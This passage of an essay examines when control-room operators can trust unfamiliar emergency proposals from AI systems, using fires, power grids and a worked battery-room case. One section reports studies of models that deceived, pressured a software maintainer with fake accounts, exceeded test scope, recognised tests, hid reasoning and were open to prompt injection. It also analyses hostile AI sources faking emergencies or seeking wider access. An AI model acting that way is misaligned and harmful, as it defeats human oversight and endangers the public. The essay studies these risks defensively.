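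Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort of checking. Every wrong route had to cross a wall, so people could test the highlighted route by following the coloured line until it hit one, which is much easier than solving a large maze. When the researchers changed the colour of the line beyond the wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But few emergency plans contain such a visible mistake, and a plan based on a wrong diagnosis can still be internally consistent.

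Other recent experiments mostly fit this account. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found no increase in overreliance when explanations pointed to specific evidence, but it warns that a system could mislead people by choosing which evidence to show. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how much people relied on the AI system without making their decisions more accurate, and the most persuasive ones slowed people down.

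A better AI system's mistakes are not necessarily easier to see. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the reasoning. In a larger test with AI models as judges, the most accurate systems tended to give the reasoning that was least helpful for catching their errors. Information from outside the reasoning, such as a separate fact-check or a comparison with the system's other attempts at the same problem, did help. Rewording the reasoning or adding expressions of doubt did not.

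### Weick's five-line briefing

In *South Canyon Revisited*, Weick proposes a short, five-part briefing for crews. The leader says what they face, what they should do, why, and what to watch for, then asks them to talk. He bases it partly on research into cockpit crews, who also often work with strangers and who perform better after good briefings. He does not cite a test of the five-part briefing itself.

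Dodge's order at the escape fire might have sounded like this:

| Line | What Dodge might have shouted | Words |
|---|---|---|
| What I think we face | "The fire will catch us before the ridge." | 8 |
| What we should do | "Follow me into the ashes and lie down." | 8 |
| Why | "Burned grass can't burn again." | 5 |
| What to watch | "Watch for a gap in the flames." | 7 |
| Now talk to me | "Can anyone see a better way?" | 6 |

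The 34-word briefing takes 17 seconds to shout at two words a second, a reasonable pace, and any reply would add to that. Rothermel estimates that the men stopped beside Dodge for at most 15 seconds, so the full briefing was too long by then. Dodge could have shouted "Into the ashes! Burned grass can't burn again!" in about four seconds and repeated it twice as the line went past.

The five words of explanation would probably have been worth the time. Rumsey thought he would surely have gone in if he had understood the method, and the first line corrects the mistake that made the ridge attractive. The invitation to talk is the hardest line to keep in an emergency, but it is the only one through which Dodge could have learned something he did not know, such as where there was a gap in the rocks.

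Ten minutes earlier, there had been time for all five. When Dodge turned the crew around, they were walking at about 170 feet a minute, and the fire was at least 450 feet away. Even if everyone had stopped to listen for 17 seconds, they would have covered about 48 feet less. Dodge had not yet thought of lighting an escape fire, but he could have told them that the way to the river was blocked and that they should get onto burned ground if the fire caught up.

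An AI system could display the same five lines. An operator reading four words a second would read 34 words in about nine seconds. The action should probably come first when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, if they saw the AI recommendation before forming their own opinion. For the last line, a specific question would be more useful than an open one. For example, a control-room system could display "Is anyone working at the substation?" when it proposes to switch one, since the operators may know this even if the system does not.

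### Simulating a strange switch

Electricity grids offer a better check than any briefing, because operators can often simulate a strange action before they carry it out. Suppose that power station A produces 100 megawatts, station B produces 200, and both supply a city. Three identical lines join A, B and the city in a triangle. Electricity spreads over every available route, so two thirds of each station's output takes the direct line to the city and one third goes round through the other station. The line from A to the city carries

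⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 200 ≈ 133 megawatts.

If the line from A has a limit of 120 megawatts, it is overloaded. A controller might then propose disconnecting the healthy line between A and B. This would stop power from B flowing through A, although removing a line from an overloaded grid looks wrong. The line from A would then carry 100 megawatts and the line from B would carry 200, which is safe if B's line can take 220.

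Changing the connections inside a substation can have a similar effect. Lines meet there at conductors called busbars, and moving a line from one busbar to another changes the routes that electricity can take. A large grid has far too many possible arrangements for anyone to know them all.

A simulation check has four steps:

1. Load the latest measurements into a model of the grid.
2. Apply the proposed switch and calculate the flow on every line.
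3. Compare the results with the lines' limits, and with a second run in which nobody acts.
4. Repeat the calculation with each important line missing in turn, in case another one fails.

The third step estimates the results of both the proposal and the fallback. This check does not depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal, so it works even when nobody can explain the proposal. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a learned assistant that suggests switching actions in less than a second, shows their likely results and leaves the decision to the operator.

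An engineer who can read a controller's rules still needs to simulate its actions. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a controller on a model grid with 14 substations and copied its behaviour into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can follow. The tree kept the grid running for a full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, against 37 for the original controller and 3 for doing nothing. But in one successful run it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected, while the original depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. An engineer who read the tree would therefore learn little about why the original chose an action, even though their choices matched in 78% of test cases.

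The strongest evidence for simulating first comes from the 2026 AI4RealNet competition. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that kept a simulated grid running for a week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios. The controller lists possible actions, simulates most of them ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the best result. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The controller is not learned, and the learned components that the team tried brought no detectable improvement.

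A source of proposals can be useful even if following them unchecked is worse than doing nothing, provided a reliable check filters them. The controller included an existing optimiser that completed only 70 of 764 practice scenarios when it ran alone, fewer than the 152 completed with no action at all. The controller simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them, and it completed 706 scenarios with the optimiser and 631 without it. Other parts of the controller also helped, so simulation does not account for the whole result.

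The 189 completed scenarios are weaker evidence about real emergencies. The controller's simulations leave out unannounced outages, which are a common cause of emergencies. The controller also exploits a competition rule under which the simulated attacker stops attacking a region if one of certain lines there is already disconnected. It disconnects one such line in each region in advance, without simulating that step, which cut the number of attacks in the practice runs from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker could choose another line. The team also tested the controller on only one network.

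The competition grid is itself a computer model, so the controller's forecasts were probably more accurate than they would be on a real grid. A simulation can also test for the wrong problem. For example, a check only for overloaded lines would have missed the excess voltage that brought down the Iberian grid.

GridOptions gives operators in control rooms a slower form of this check. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls it the first decision-support tool for such switching to reach control rooms. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it compares several plans so that operators do not have to simply accept or reject one recommendation. Operators cannot yet enter their own plan for comparison, which would help them judge their fallback, and the tool does not show how uncertain its results are. Because operators use it to plan ahead, their experience does not show how well people read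 a simulation when they have only a minute to act.

Language-model agents can now run simulations too. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software from the French grid operator RTE that lets an agent load a network, remove lines and report which limits the grid would break. The software has worked in preliminary tests but has not yet been benchmarked. If the same agent proposes an action and sets up the simulation, a misunderstanding about the grid can make both wrong. The check is more independent if the simulator takes its data directly from the grid and always runs the same tests.

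### Cheaper checks and how they fail

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. Suppose again that *q* is 0.66 for the strange order, and that 95% of sound orders and 10% of unsound ones pass a test. With the survival figures assumed for Mann Gulch, the test raises the chance of survival by about 16 percentage points for a person whose fallback gives a 0.6 chance. If the fallback gives only a 0.13 chance, following the order is about as good as refusing it even after a failed test, so the test adds less than a tenth of a point and isn't worth even a one-second delay.

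When no simulator is available, operators can sometimes try a small part of the action. A doctor can raise a drug dose in steps, and grid staff can connect one shunt reactor and see whether the voltage falls. This works if the small part quickly produces a smaller but visible version of the full effect. In Ohio, where the grid needed a cut of 1,500 megawatts, a trial cut of 100 megawatts would have failed as a test if it had made no visible difference. Something else may also change during the trial and hide its effect. An action that looks reversible may also be impossible to undo in time. Under the AI4RealNet rules, for example, nobody can switch a line again for 15 minutes.

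Operators can also ask a second system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one, but adding two more did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people followed them too readily. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

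Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when they share mistakes, as with the guru's followers in Goldman's argument. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right in 93% of the cases where all three agree (0.343 / 0.370). Now suppose that in one emergency in ten a faulty sensor leads all three to the same wrong answer, and that each is still right 70% of the time overall. Their unanimous advice is then right only 79% of the time. Products from different companies may still share a sensor, a grid model or training data, so a difference in manufacturer is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

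The fastest check is a single reading that would be clearly different if the proposal were unsound. If an AI system proposes connecting every shunt reactor because the voltage is too high, a voltmeter can settle whether the voltage really is high, but only if the system does not use that meter too. A reading can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as the panel light did at Three Mile Island, or if it looks the same in opposite situations, as the water level did there.

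## How does an AI system differ from a trusted foreman?

Operators who have no time to check a proposal independently must rely on what they know about its source. Dodge's crew knew that he was an experienced foreman, though he had never worked on a fire with any of them. Operators may have used their AI system every day for years, and its developers may have tested it on more emergencies than any foreman lives through. But some reasons for trusting a foreman do not apply to an AI system, which can also go wrong in ways that a foreman rarely does.

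### Shared danger, blame and experience

Dodge lay down in his own fire. Anyone who saw him do it had good evidence that he believed in his plan, because he would die if it failed. He could still have been wrong. An AI system cannot give this evidence of sincerity. If its plan fails, the operators and the public suffer, and its developer may lose a contract months later. But fear and exhaustion do not affect the system's calculations as they might affect a man running uphill from a fire.

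Dodge also had to explain his order to a board of review, and a foreman who expects that has a reason to be careful. A board can't punish software, though it can hold the developer or the employer responsible. Investigators may learn more from software than from a foreman, because engineers can often rerun a program on the same data. Nobody can now establish how many men Dodge spoke to. What investigators learn can help later crews, but it gives the crew facing the emergency little reason to follow the system's proposal.

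An AI system could have more experience of rare emergencies than a foreman does. Dodge's 16 seasons included no escape fires. Developers could run an AI system through thousands of simulated grid collapses, including hundreds in which the right action was a strange one, and count its mistakes. The results for one copy would apply to every identical copy, but so would any faults. A foreman who misjudges grass fires endangers one crew, while a fault in a program that 50 companies use could mislead all 50 at the same time.

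Engineers can also question an AI system for weeks about a thousand variations of one plan, whereas the smokejumpers had at most 15 seconds with Dodge. Such questioning is useful only if the system's answers match what it later does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a model from the AI company Anthropic, done for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated hacking exercises, the model frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

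### Does good routine work predict good emergency work?

A poor routine record is a good reason to distrust a system in an emergency, but a good record is a weaker reason to trust it. Two systems could each have dealt correctly with 10,000 overloaded power lines, even though one has learned how electricity spreads through a network and the other has learned only that moving generation away from an overloaded line usually works. Because their records are identical, operators will not see the difference until the usual remedy fails.

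Simulated emergencies are better evidence, but the number of tests can mislead. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an AI system has handled 1,000 emergencies without a bad proposal, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of bad proposals is about 0.3%. But if it proposed something strange in only 20 of those emergencies, the bound for strange proposals is about 14%. Developers who want evidence about strange proposals have to simulate the emergencies that call for them.

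Some real emergencies may also be unlike any that were simulated. If one in ten is, and nobody knows how the system behaves in those, its overall failure rate could be as high as 10%, even if it passed a million simulated tests. A foreman's experience can have the same gap, as Dodge's did with escape fires.

### Three ways in which the source can be bad

The system may make mistakes in conditions its training did not cover, such as sensor readings its developers never included or several rare faults at once. These mistakes are not deliberate, so they need not favour anyone, and the system may miss a real emergency as easily as report a false one. An independent instrument has a good chance of exposing them, because nobody has rigged it to agree with the system.

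An attacker may have taken over the AI system or the data it reads, and can then choose what it proposes and when. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the AISI study, achieved the best result yet on one outside test of resistance to prompt injection, but it is not immune. The people who write a model's standing instructions can also influence it. Anthropic found that a later version, Mythos 5.1, was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to make claims it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low.

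A misaligned system may work well for as long as good work serves its own goals. Its record on routine work could therefore look the same as that of a system that shares its operators' goals.

In one documented case, a model pressured a person whose approval it needed. In July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with a task on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI reported no real-world harm.

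Like an operator, the maintainer could accept or reject a proposal. But the testers had asked the model to hack something, given it internet access and run it without its usual safeguards against hacking. The incident is evidence that a model may pressure a gatekeeper in order to finish an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for a hidden aim of its own.

### Why a false emergency would suit a hostile source

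Attackers and misaligned systems both benefit if operators believe they have only a minute to act. A short deadline leaves no time for most checks and gives operators a reason to skip a second signature or a call to a colleague. It also makes a strange action easier to accept, since people expect strange measures in a crisis.

The worse operators think their fallback is, the less confidence they need before following a proposal. A hostile source can therefore also persuade operators by exaggerating the emergency until the alternative looks hopeless, even if its plan doesn't look good. Operators may examine the plan closely but accept the description of the danger without checking it.

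An alarm about a very rare emergency needs more support from outside the AI system than an alarm about a familiar danger, because it is more likely to be fake. Suppose that 1,000 control rooms use a system, and that an attacker controls it in one of them and fakes one extreme emergency this year. If each control room has a real emergency of that kind every ten years, there will be about 100 real alarms this year and one false one. If each has one every thousand years, there will be about one of each, so an operator who sees the alarm has an even chance of facing an attack.

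Operators can also be too quick to suspect an attack. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and an operator who had treated the warning signs as a probable attack would have lost the little time available to respond. An attacker could also discredit a sound system so that operators ignore it when they need it.

### What researchers have found in current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to July 15, 2026, argues that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the report, explains that much of this argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. The absence of such evidence is reassuring only if that claim is true. The report lists among its limitations that the models may be better at hiding misbehaviour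 than Anthropic believes.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

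The report and the review concern catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging safety research, rather than advice to a control room. METR's reason for agreeing should still worry operators, because the limits on capability that reassured METR will weaken as systems get better at devising sound emergency plans that nobody has thought of.

All this evidence is harder to interpret because models sometimes treat a situation as a test. In November 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from an investigator with access to the model's internal workings. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how treating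 situations as tests changed the model's behaviour.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI reported in December that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. This does not contradict the 43%, because the tests were different and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. The AISI study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes more generally that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

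So far, a model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to have a small effect on its behaviour. Anthropic found only modest effects when it assessed another model, Claude Sonnet 5. In an earlier assessment, described by the blogger akulakov in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, researchers suppressed a model's internal signals of being in a test, and the model then behaved slightly but consistently worse. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests like the one in July. The two explanations are better training and awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

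Simulated emergencies are especially prone to this problem because extreme scenarios tend to look artificial. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme tests. The company explained, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to represent "the real extreme situations" they imitated. The thousands of simulated emergencies that seemed to be the machine's great advantage over Dodge may therefore be less useful for a language model than for a simpler program such as the KTH controller, which sees only packet counts and has no way of detecting a test.

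An AI system could also make the opposite mistake and take a real emergency for a drill. It might then propose a reckless action because it assumed that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation when a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

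None of these findings gives a probability that a control-room system is misaligned. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only show that the models learned in training to do well on the tests.

### Can people check a plan they could not have devised?

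If people can check such plans, they can use a source they do not trust. Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly with much more capable AI systems in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot foresee all the consequences of a plan from a system that is smarter than they are in the relevant field. He has illustrated this with an air conditioner. Medieval craftsmen with a good enough drawing might have built one and inspected every part, yet still been surprised by the cold air, because nobody knew the law relating the pressure of a gas to its temperature.

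In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. People who believe the principle often think of problems such as equations, where anyone can substitute the answer and see whether it works, but computer scientists select such problems partly because their solutions are easy to check.

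Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Based on experience in research and development, he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, argued similarly that year that people can recognise a better phone or a stronger chess player without being able to build the phone or win the game.

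A second AI system can also help people check a proposal. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each looks for flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to settle the point they end up disagreeing on. The method depends on flaws being easier to expose than to conceal, and Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt a similar assumption.

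For emergency actions, Christiano's side has the better examples. None of the smokejumpers thought of burning the grass, but Rumsey believed he would have accepted the idea if he had seen it on a blackboard first. An engineer who would never have thought of disconnecting a healthy power line can calculate the resulting flows and see that it helps. The physics of grass fires and power lines is well understood, whereas people in the Middle Ages didn't know the physics behind an air conditioner. The doubters are right that a check can miss harms nobody thinks to look for, such as a rise in voltage when the check covers only overloaded lines. Even a check that is much easier than devising the plan may take longer than the time available to decide.

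Checks lose much of their value when the source wants to deceive. In the earlier example, passing a test raised the odds that a plan was sound to 18 to 1, from 1.9 to 1. That works for a source that makes honest mistakes. Now suppose the source is hostile whenever its plan is unsound, and can tell in advance which plans will pass. If it has 20 unsound plans to choose from, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

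1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A pass then raises the odds only to about 2.1 to 1, hardly better than having no test. Christiano's examples from research mostly involve colleagues who want their work to succeed, so the examples support using checks against honest error more than against deception.

### Stopping and unlocking

Operators who cannot tell which kind of source they have might treat a proposal according to what it would do, accepting one to pause or isolate something more readily than one to disable a safeguard or give the system more access.

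There are two reasons for this asymmetry. People can often restart what they have paused, so a mistaken pause tends to do less harm than mistakenly granting access. A hostile source can also do more with wider access than with a pause. Suppose that one system in 1,000 is hostile, and that hostile systems would ask for wider access in half of their emergencies and sound ones in 1% of theirs. A request for access then raises the probability that the system is hostile from 0.1% to about 5%. If hostile and sound systems are equally likely to propose a pause, the probability stays at 0.1% after such a proposal. The access may also outlast the emergency, giving a hostile system further chances to do harm.

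The asymmetry gives good guidance in some of the earlier cases and bad guidance in others.

| Action | What the asymmetry suggests | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island | Accept, as a pause; or resist, as disabling a safeguard | The answer depends on the description |
| Cutting off Cleveland | Accept, as isolation | An attacker who wants a blackout would propose the same thing |
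| Switching off the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down | Resist, as disabling a safeguard | The safeguard was causing the danger |
| Letting an AI system connect Spain's remaining reactors itself | Resist, as wider access | Staff could not switch them by hand in time |

At Three Mile Island, the operators created danger by stopping one pump and slowing another. They could have called this a cautious, reversible step, and in a sense it was, since the pumps still worked. But the reactor kept heating while they waited. A pause is safe only if the plant stays safe when left alone. A stopped conveyor belt stays safe, but a reactor that has just shut down still needs cooling, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

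The word "pause" is therefore unreliable, and operators do better to ask what the equipment was preventing. Stopping the pump counts as disabling a safeguard under that test. The test would not have helped the 737 MAX crews, who needed to recognise that a protective system was acting on false readings.

Cleveland is a harder case because the pause itself does the harm. Disconnecting customers would do little to help a hostile source spread through a company's network, but it would achieve the source's aim if that aim was to hurt the city. Operators should accept isolation more readily only where a needless interruption would do little harm, which might be true of one office computer but would not be true of a hospital's electricity.

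The advice on access is sounder. In most emergencies an operator can carry out the proposed action, so the system needs no new access. The Spanish reactors are an exception because operating them by hand was too slow, but engineers could have foreseen that need and given a system control of the reactors alone. If a system asks for broad new access during a crisis when a narrow permission or manual action would be enough, its operators have a reason to doubt it.

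## What should be agreed and practised before an emergency?

An operator who first sees an unfamiliar proposal during an emergency has to work out, within the decision window, how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it and how good the fallback is. The operator also has to know which instrument could check the proposal and who has the right to accept it. Most of the answers do not depend on the particular emergency. Engineers can work out months ahead how long a vent takes to open, how many people a switch would leave without power and how often a detector gives a false reading. During the emergency, operators then only have to recognise what kind of action the system is proposing and read the agreed instrument.

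### Four standing rules

How confident an operator needs to be before following a proposal depends on how much harm the action could prevent and how much it could add. A company can therefore sort actions by how easily staff could undo them, how much harm they would do if the proposal were unsound, and how long staff would have to decide. The table gives a standing rule for each class. These rules combine evidence from fires, cockpits, control rooms and experiments. No regulator has issued them, and nobody has tested them as a set.

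| Standing rule | Can staff undo the action? | Harm if the proposal is unsound | Decision window | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at once | Yes, quickly | Small, such as lost work | Seconds | Clear people out of a corridor |
| Follow after one named check | Only partly | Serious, but mostly confined to the site | Longer than the check takes | Connect every shunt reactor if a separate voltmeter reads high |
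| Follow only with a second person's consent | No | Serious for people outside the site | Long enough for two people to look | Cut off a district's electricity |
| Never follow | No | No clear limit | Any | Give the AI system lasting control of new equipment |

Pilots must obey a resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system at once, even though a wrong one could kill them. But these advisories come from a short, rehearsed list with a long record. A company should want similar evidence before it tells staff to take any other dangerous action at once.

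An agreed check has to be specific. "Check the voltage" leaves the operator to choose a meter and decide what counts as high. A usable rule specifies which meter to use, what reading counts as high, how many seconds the check may take, and what to do if there is no reading.

Requiring a second person's consent stops more unsound proposals, but also more sound ones. Suppose that each of two operators, judging alone, would stop 70% of unsound proposals and 20% of sound ones. If both must consent and they judge independently, they stop 91% of the unsound proposals (1 − 0.3²) and 36% of the sound ones (1 − 0.8²). This is worthwhile only if acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act. The benefit also shrinks if each operator relies on the other to look carefully. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk when they applied their oversight framework to hiring, where two people were formally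 responsible for overseeing the same system. The second operator should therefore check the instruments before hearing the first one's opinion. If there is only a minute to act, both operators need to be in the room already.

Staff can decide separately on each action in a proposal. If an AI system tells them to evacuate a hall, shut a valve and give the system control of all the other valves, they can evacuate at once, check before shutting the valve and refuse to hand over control.

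A company can also make an action less dangerous by limiting it. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a system that sends disaster advice to residents, volunteers and city staff. The system limits how far a message can spread, allows time to withdraw it, and passes the decision to a person when its confidence is low. Letting a grid program control only the shunt reactors would be a similar limit.

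### A worked incident: fire in a battery room

This incident is invented, and its times, probabilities and costs are assumptions, but the danger is real. In April 2019, gas from failing batteries built up inside a closed storage building in Arizona and exploded after firefighters opened the door, although the fire-suppression system had already gone off.

A data centre keeps its backup batteries in a separate room. When the smoke alarm sounds, automatic equipment waits 90 seconds for people to leave, then closes the vents, stops the fans and floods the room with a gas that puts out fires. Staff have learned that fresh air feeds a fire. One night the AI system proposes cancelling the gas release, leaving the vents open and running the fans at full speed. It explains that a battery is giving off flammable gas, which could explode in a sealed room.

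Managers considered this action months ago. They estimated that if the system was right, sealing the room would do 10 units of harm that ventilation would prevent. If the fire was an ordinary one in a cable, the fans would add 2 units by spreading it. Operators should therefore ventilate when

q > 2 / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.17.

The managers used simulated fires to estimate *q*, the probability that this proposal is sound, at 0.5. That is high enough to justify following the proposal without a check. But the room has a gas detector that the AI system can neither read nor control. The detector reads high in 95% of the fires where ventilation is right and in 5% of the others. A high reading raises *q* to 0.95 and a low one reduces it to 0.05, so the reading can change the decision. The table shows the harm the managers would expect from wrong decisions over 20 such alarms.

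| Standing rule | Expected harm over 20 alarms |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | 100 |
| Always follow | 20 |
| Follow if the detector reads high | 6 |

They chose the last rule and printed it on a card. The vents and fans take 10 seconds to respond, so operators have until 80 seconds after the alarm to decide.

| Seconds after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The smoke alarm sounds and the 90-second countdown starts |
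| 15 | The AI system displays its proposal and the reason |
| 20 | The shift leader finds the card; a colleague starts clearing the room and corridor, which needs no check |
| 35 | The shift leader reads the detector, which is high |
| 40 | The shift leader says "accept" aloud and confirms on the screen |
| 50 | The fans reach full speed with the vents open |
| 80 | The window would have closed |

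If the detector had read low, the shift leader would have used the fallback of letting the countdown finish. If it had given no reading, *q* would have stayed at 0.5 and the instruction on the card should still have been to ventilate. People in a hurry may mistake a missing reading for a failed check. However, an attacker who wanted the building to burn might disable the detector and then propose cancelling the gas, so a company that fears sabotage more than explosions could reasonably choose to refuse when there is no reading.

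The card must also cover the possibility that nobody answers. The company could connect the detector directly to the vents and fans, so that a high reading starts ventilation automatically after 60 seconds. The night shift would then rely on a fixed rule that engineers understood and had tested, rather than on the AI system. The system's main contribution would have come months earlier, when it proposed the strange action in a simulation and the engineers saw why it worked.

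Someone must also decide when the emergency measure ends. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes that human interventions expire after a set time or event, so that nobody can forget to switch the system back. Automatic expiry would be dangerous in the battery room, because the equipment might seal the room while the batteries were still giving off gas. A reminder to the shift leader would be safer.

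### Making strange actions familiar

Firefighters can now get the instruction in escape fires that Rumsey lacked at Mann Gulch. The 100 Fires Project's *Incident Summary Page* (2023) includes the lesson that an escape fire "in fine fuels can be a viable last resort option". The type of fuel is as important as the method, since fine fuels such as grass burn out quickly and heavy timber does not. Firefighters also visit the gulch on staff rides, which are guided discussions at the scene of a past fire. NWCG shows one group discussing Dodge's actions beside the marker for his escape fire.

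Shelter training lagged behind the equipment. The Forest Service required firefighters to carry shelters from 1977, after three people without them died on the Battlement Creek fire in Colorado, according to NWCG's *Fire Shelter History*. But firefighters also needed to learn where to use them. After the deaths at Thirtymile, NWCG's *Thirtymile Fire Debrief* (2001) recommended that crews practise using shelters together throughout the season, including who takes command and how to prepare the ground. It advised them to look for the lowest available point and a surface against which they could seal the shelter, which the people who sheltered on the rocks had lacked. It also advised leaders to get feedback confirming that people understood their instructions. NWCG now says that everyone who has to carry a shelter should practise using it before going to the fireline.

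Crews could practise dropping tools in the same way. During an ordinary exercise, the leader would give the order without warning, and everyone would put down saws and packs, keep their shelters and climb. If they timed the same climb with and without the load, each person would learn how much it slowed them down. A control-room crew could practise abandoning a half-finished procedure at the agreed signal.

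Simulator sessions should teach operators to judge proposals as well as to carry them out. A trainer could present sound and unsound proposals, familiar and unfamiliar, in equal numbers, and count how often operators accept unsound ones and reject sound ones. Half the proposals would then be unsound, probably far more than in service, so operators could learn to distrust the system too much. Trainers should tell them what share is unsound in service, as far as anyone knows.

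Operators can get some practice in a working plant when little is at stake. In Herrmann's example, an AI system warns that a pump needs replacing, and the operator leaves the pump running with a spare ready. If it keeps working, she has learned something about the system's false alarms.

Operators also need to practise with the AI system switched off. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to oversee it, partly because they get less practice. They are then less able to handle an emergency without it, and may have to follow proposals that a more practised crew could safely refuse.

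### Does such training work?

Practice probably makes people better at carrying out a known response. Guidance from the airlines' association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), reports that correct responses have depended on good initial and repeated training. This is a judgement from experience, not a controlled comparison. The collision over Überlingen also suggests that practice helps, since only the crew that had practised in a simulator obeyed its advisory, though the two crews also had different manuals. The low compliance in the radar study of European flights is a reason not to expect too much of practice.

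There is some evidence that people can also learn to be less trusting of a machine that is sometimes wrong. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated plant with the help of an automatic adviser. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. More checking is useful when there is time for it. Neither the experiment nor the shelter drills show that training helps people accept an unfamiliar proposal that is right, since NWCG recommended the drills in response to deaths and not after a trial.

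### Who decides, and what to record

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation chart does not settle who oversees a company's AI system. The company needs a named reviewer, a statement of what that person may decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating the problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

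Air traffic control shows how this could look in practice. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to AI tools that predict aircraft paths and recommend ways to avoid collisions. Their example has three layers of oversight:

- Controllers and their supervisors watch the recommendations as they arrive and can override them immediately.
- Engineers, developers and experienced controllers look for repeated errors and change the system.
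- Compliance staff check the organisation against the regulations and can suspend a system.

A controller may accept a recommendation, change it, replace it with their own decision, or ask a pilot, supervisor or ground worker to confirm it. If the risk seems high, staff can switch off part of the system and return to manual procedures, or call technical support. Many organisations also keep a basic backup ready, with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

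Gaube and colleagues say that heavy workload, or unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors, could cause this oversight to fail. Their example was an exercise in using the framework, not a trial in a working control room. The example lists the controller's options but gives no rule for choosing among them when only seconds remain. Standing rules could fill that gap, for example by forbidding controllers to ask a supervisor for confirmation when the answer would arrive too late to act on.

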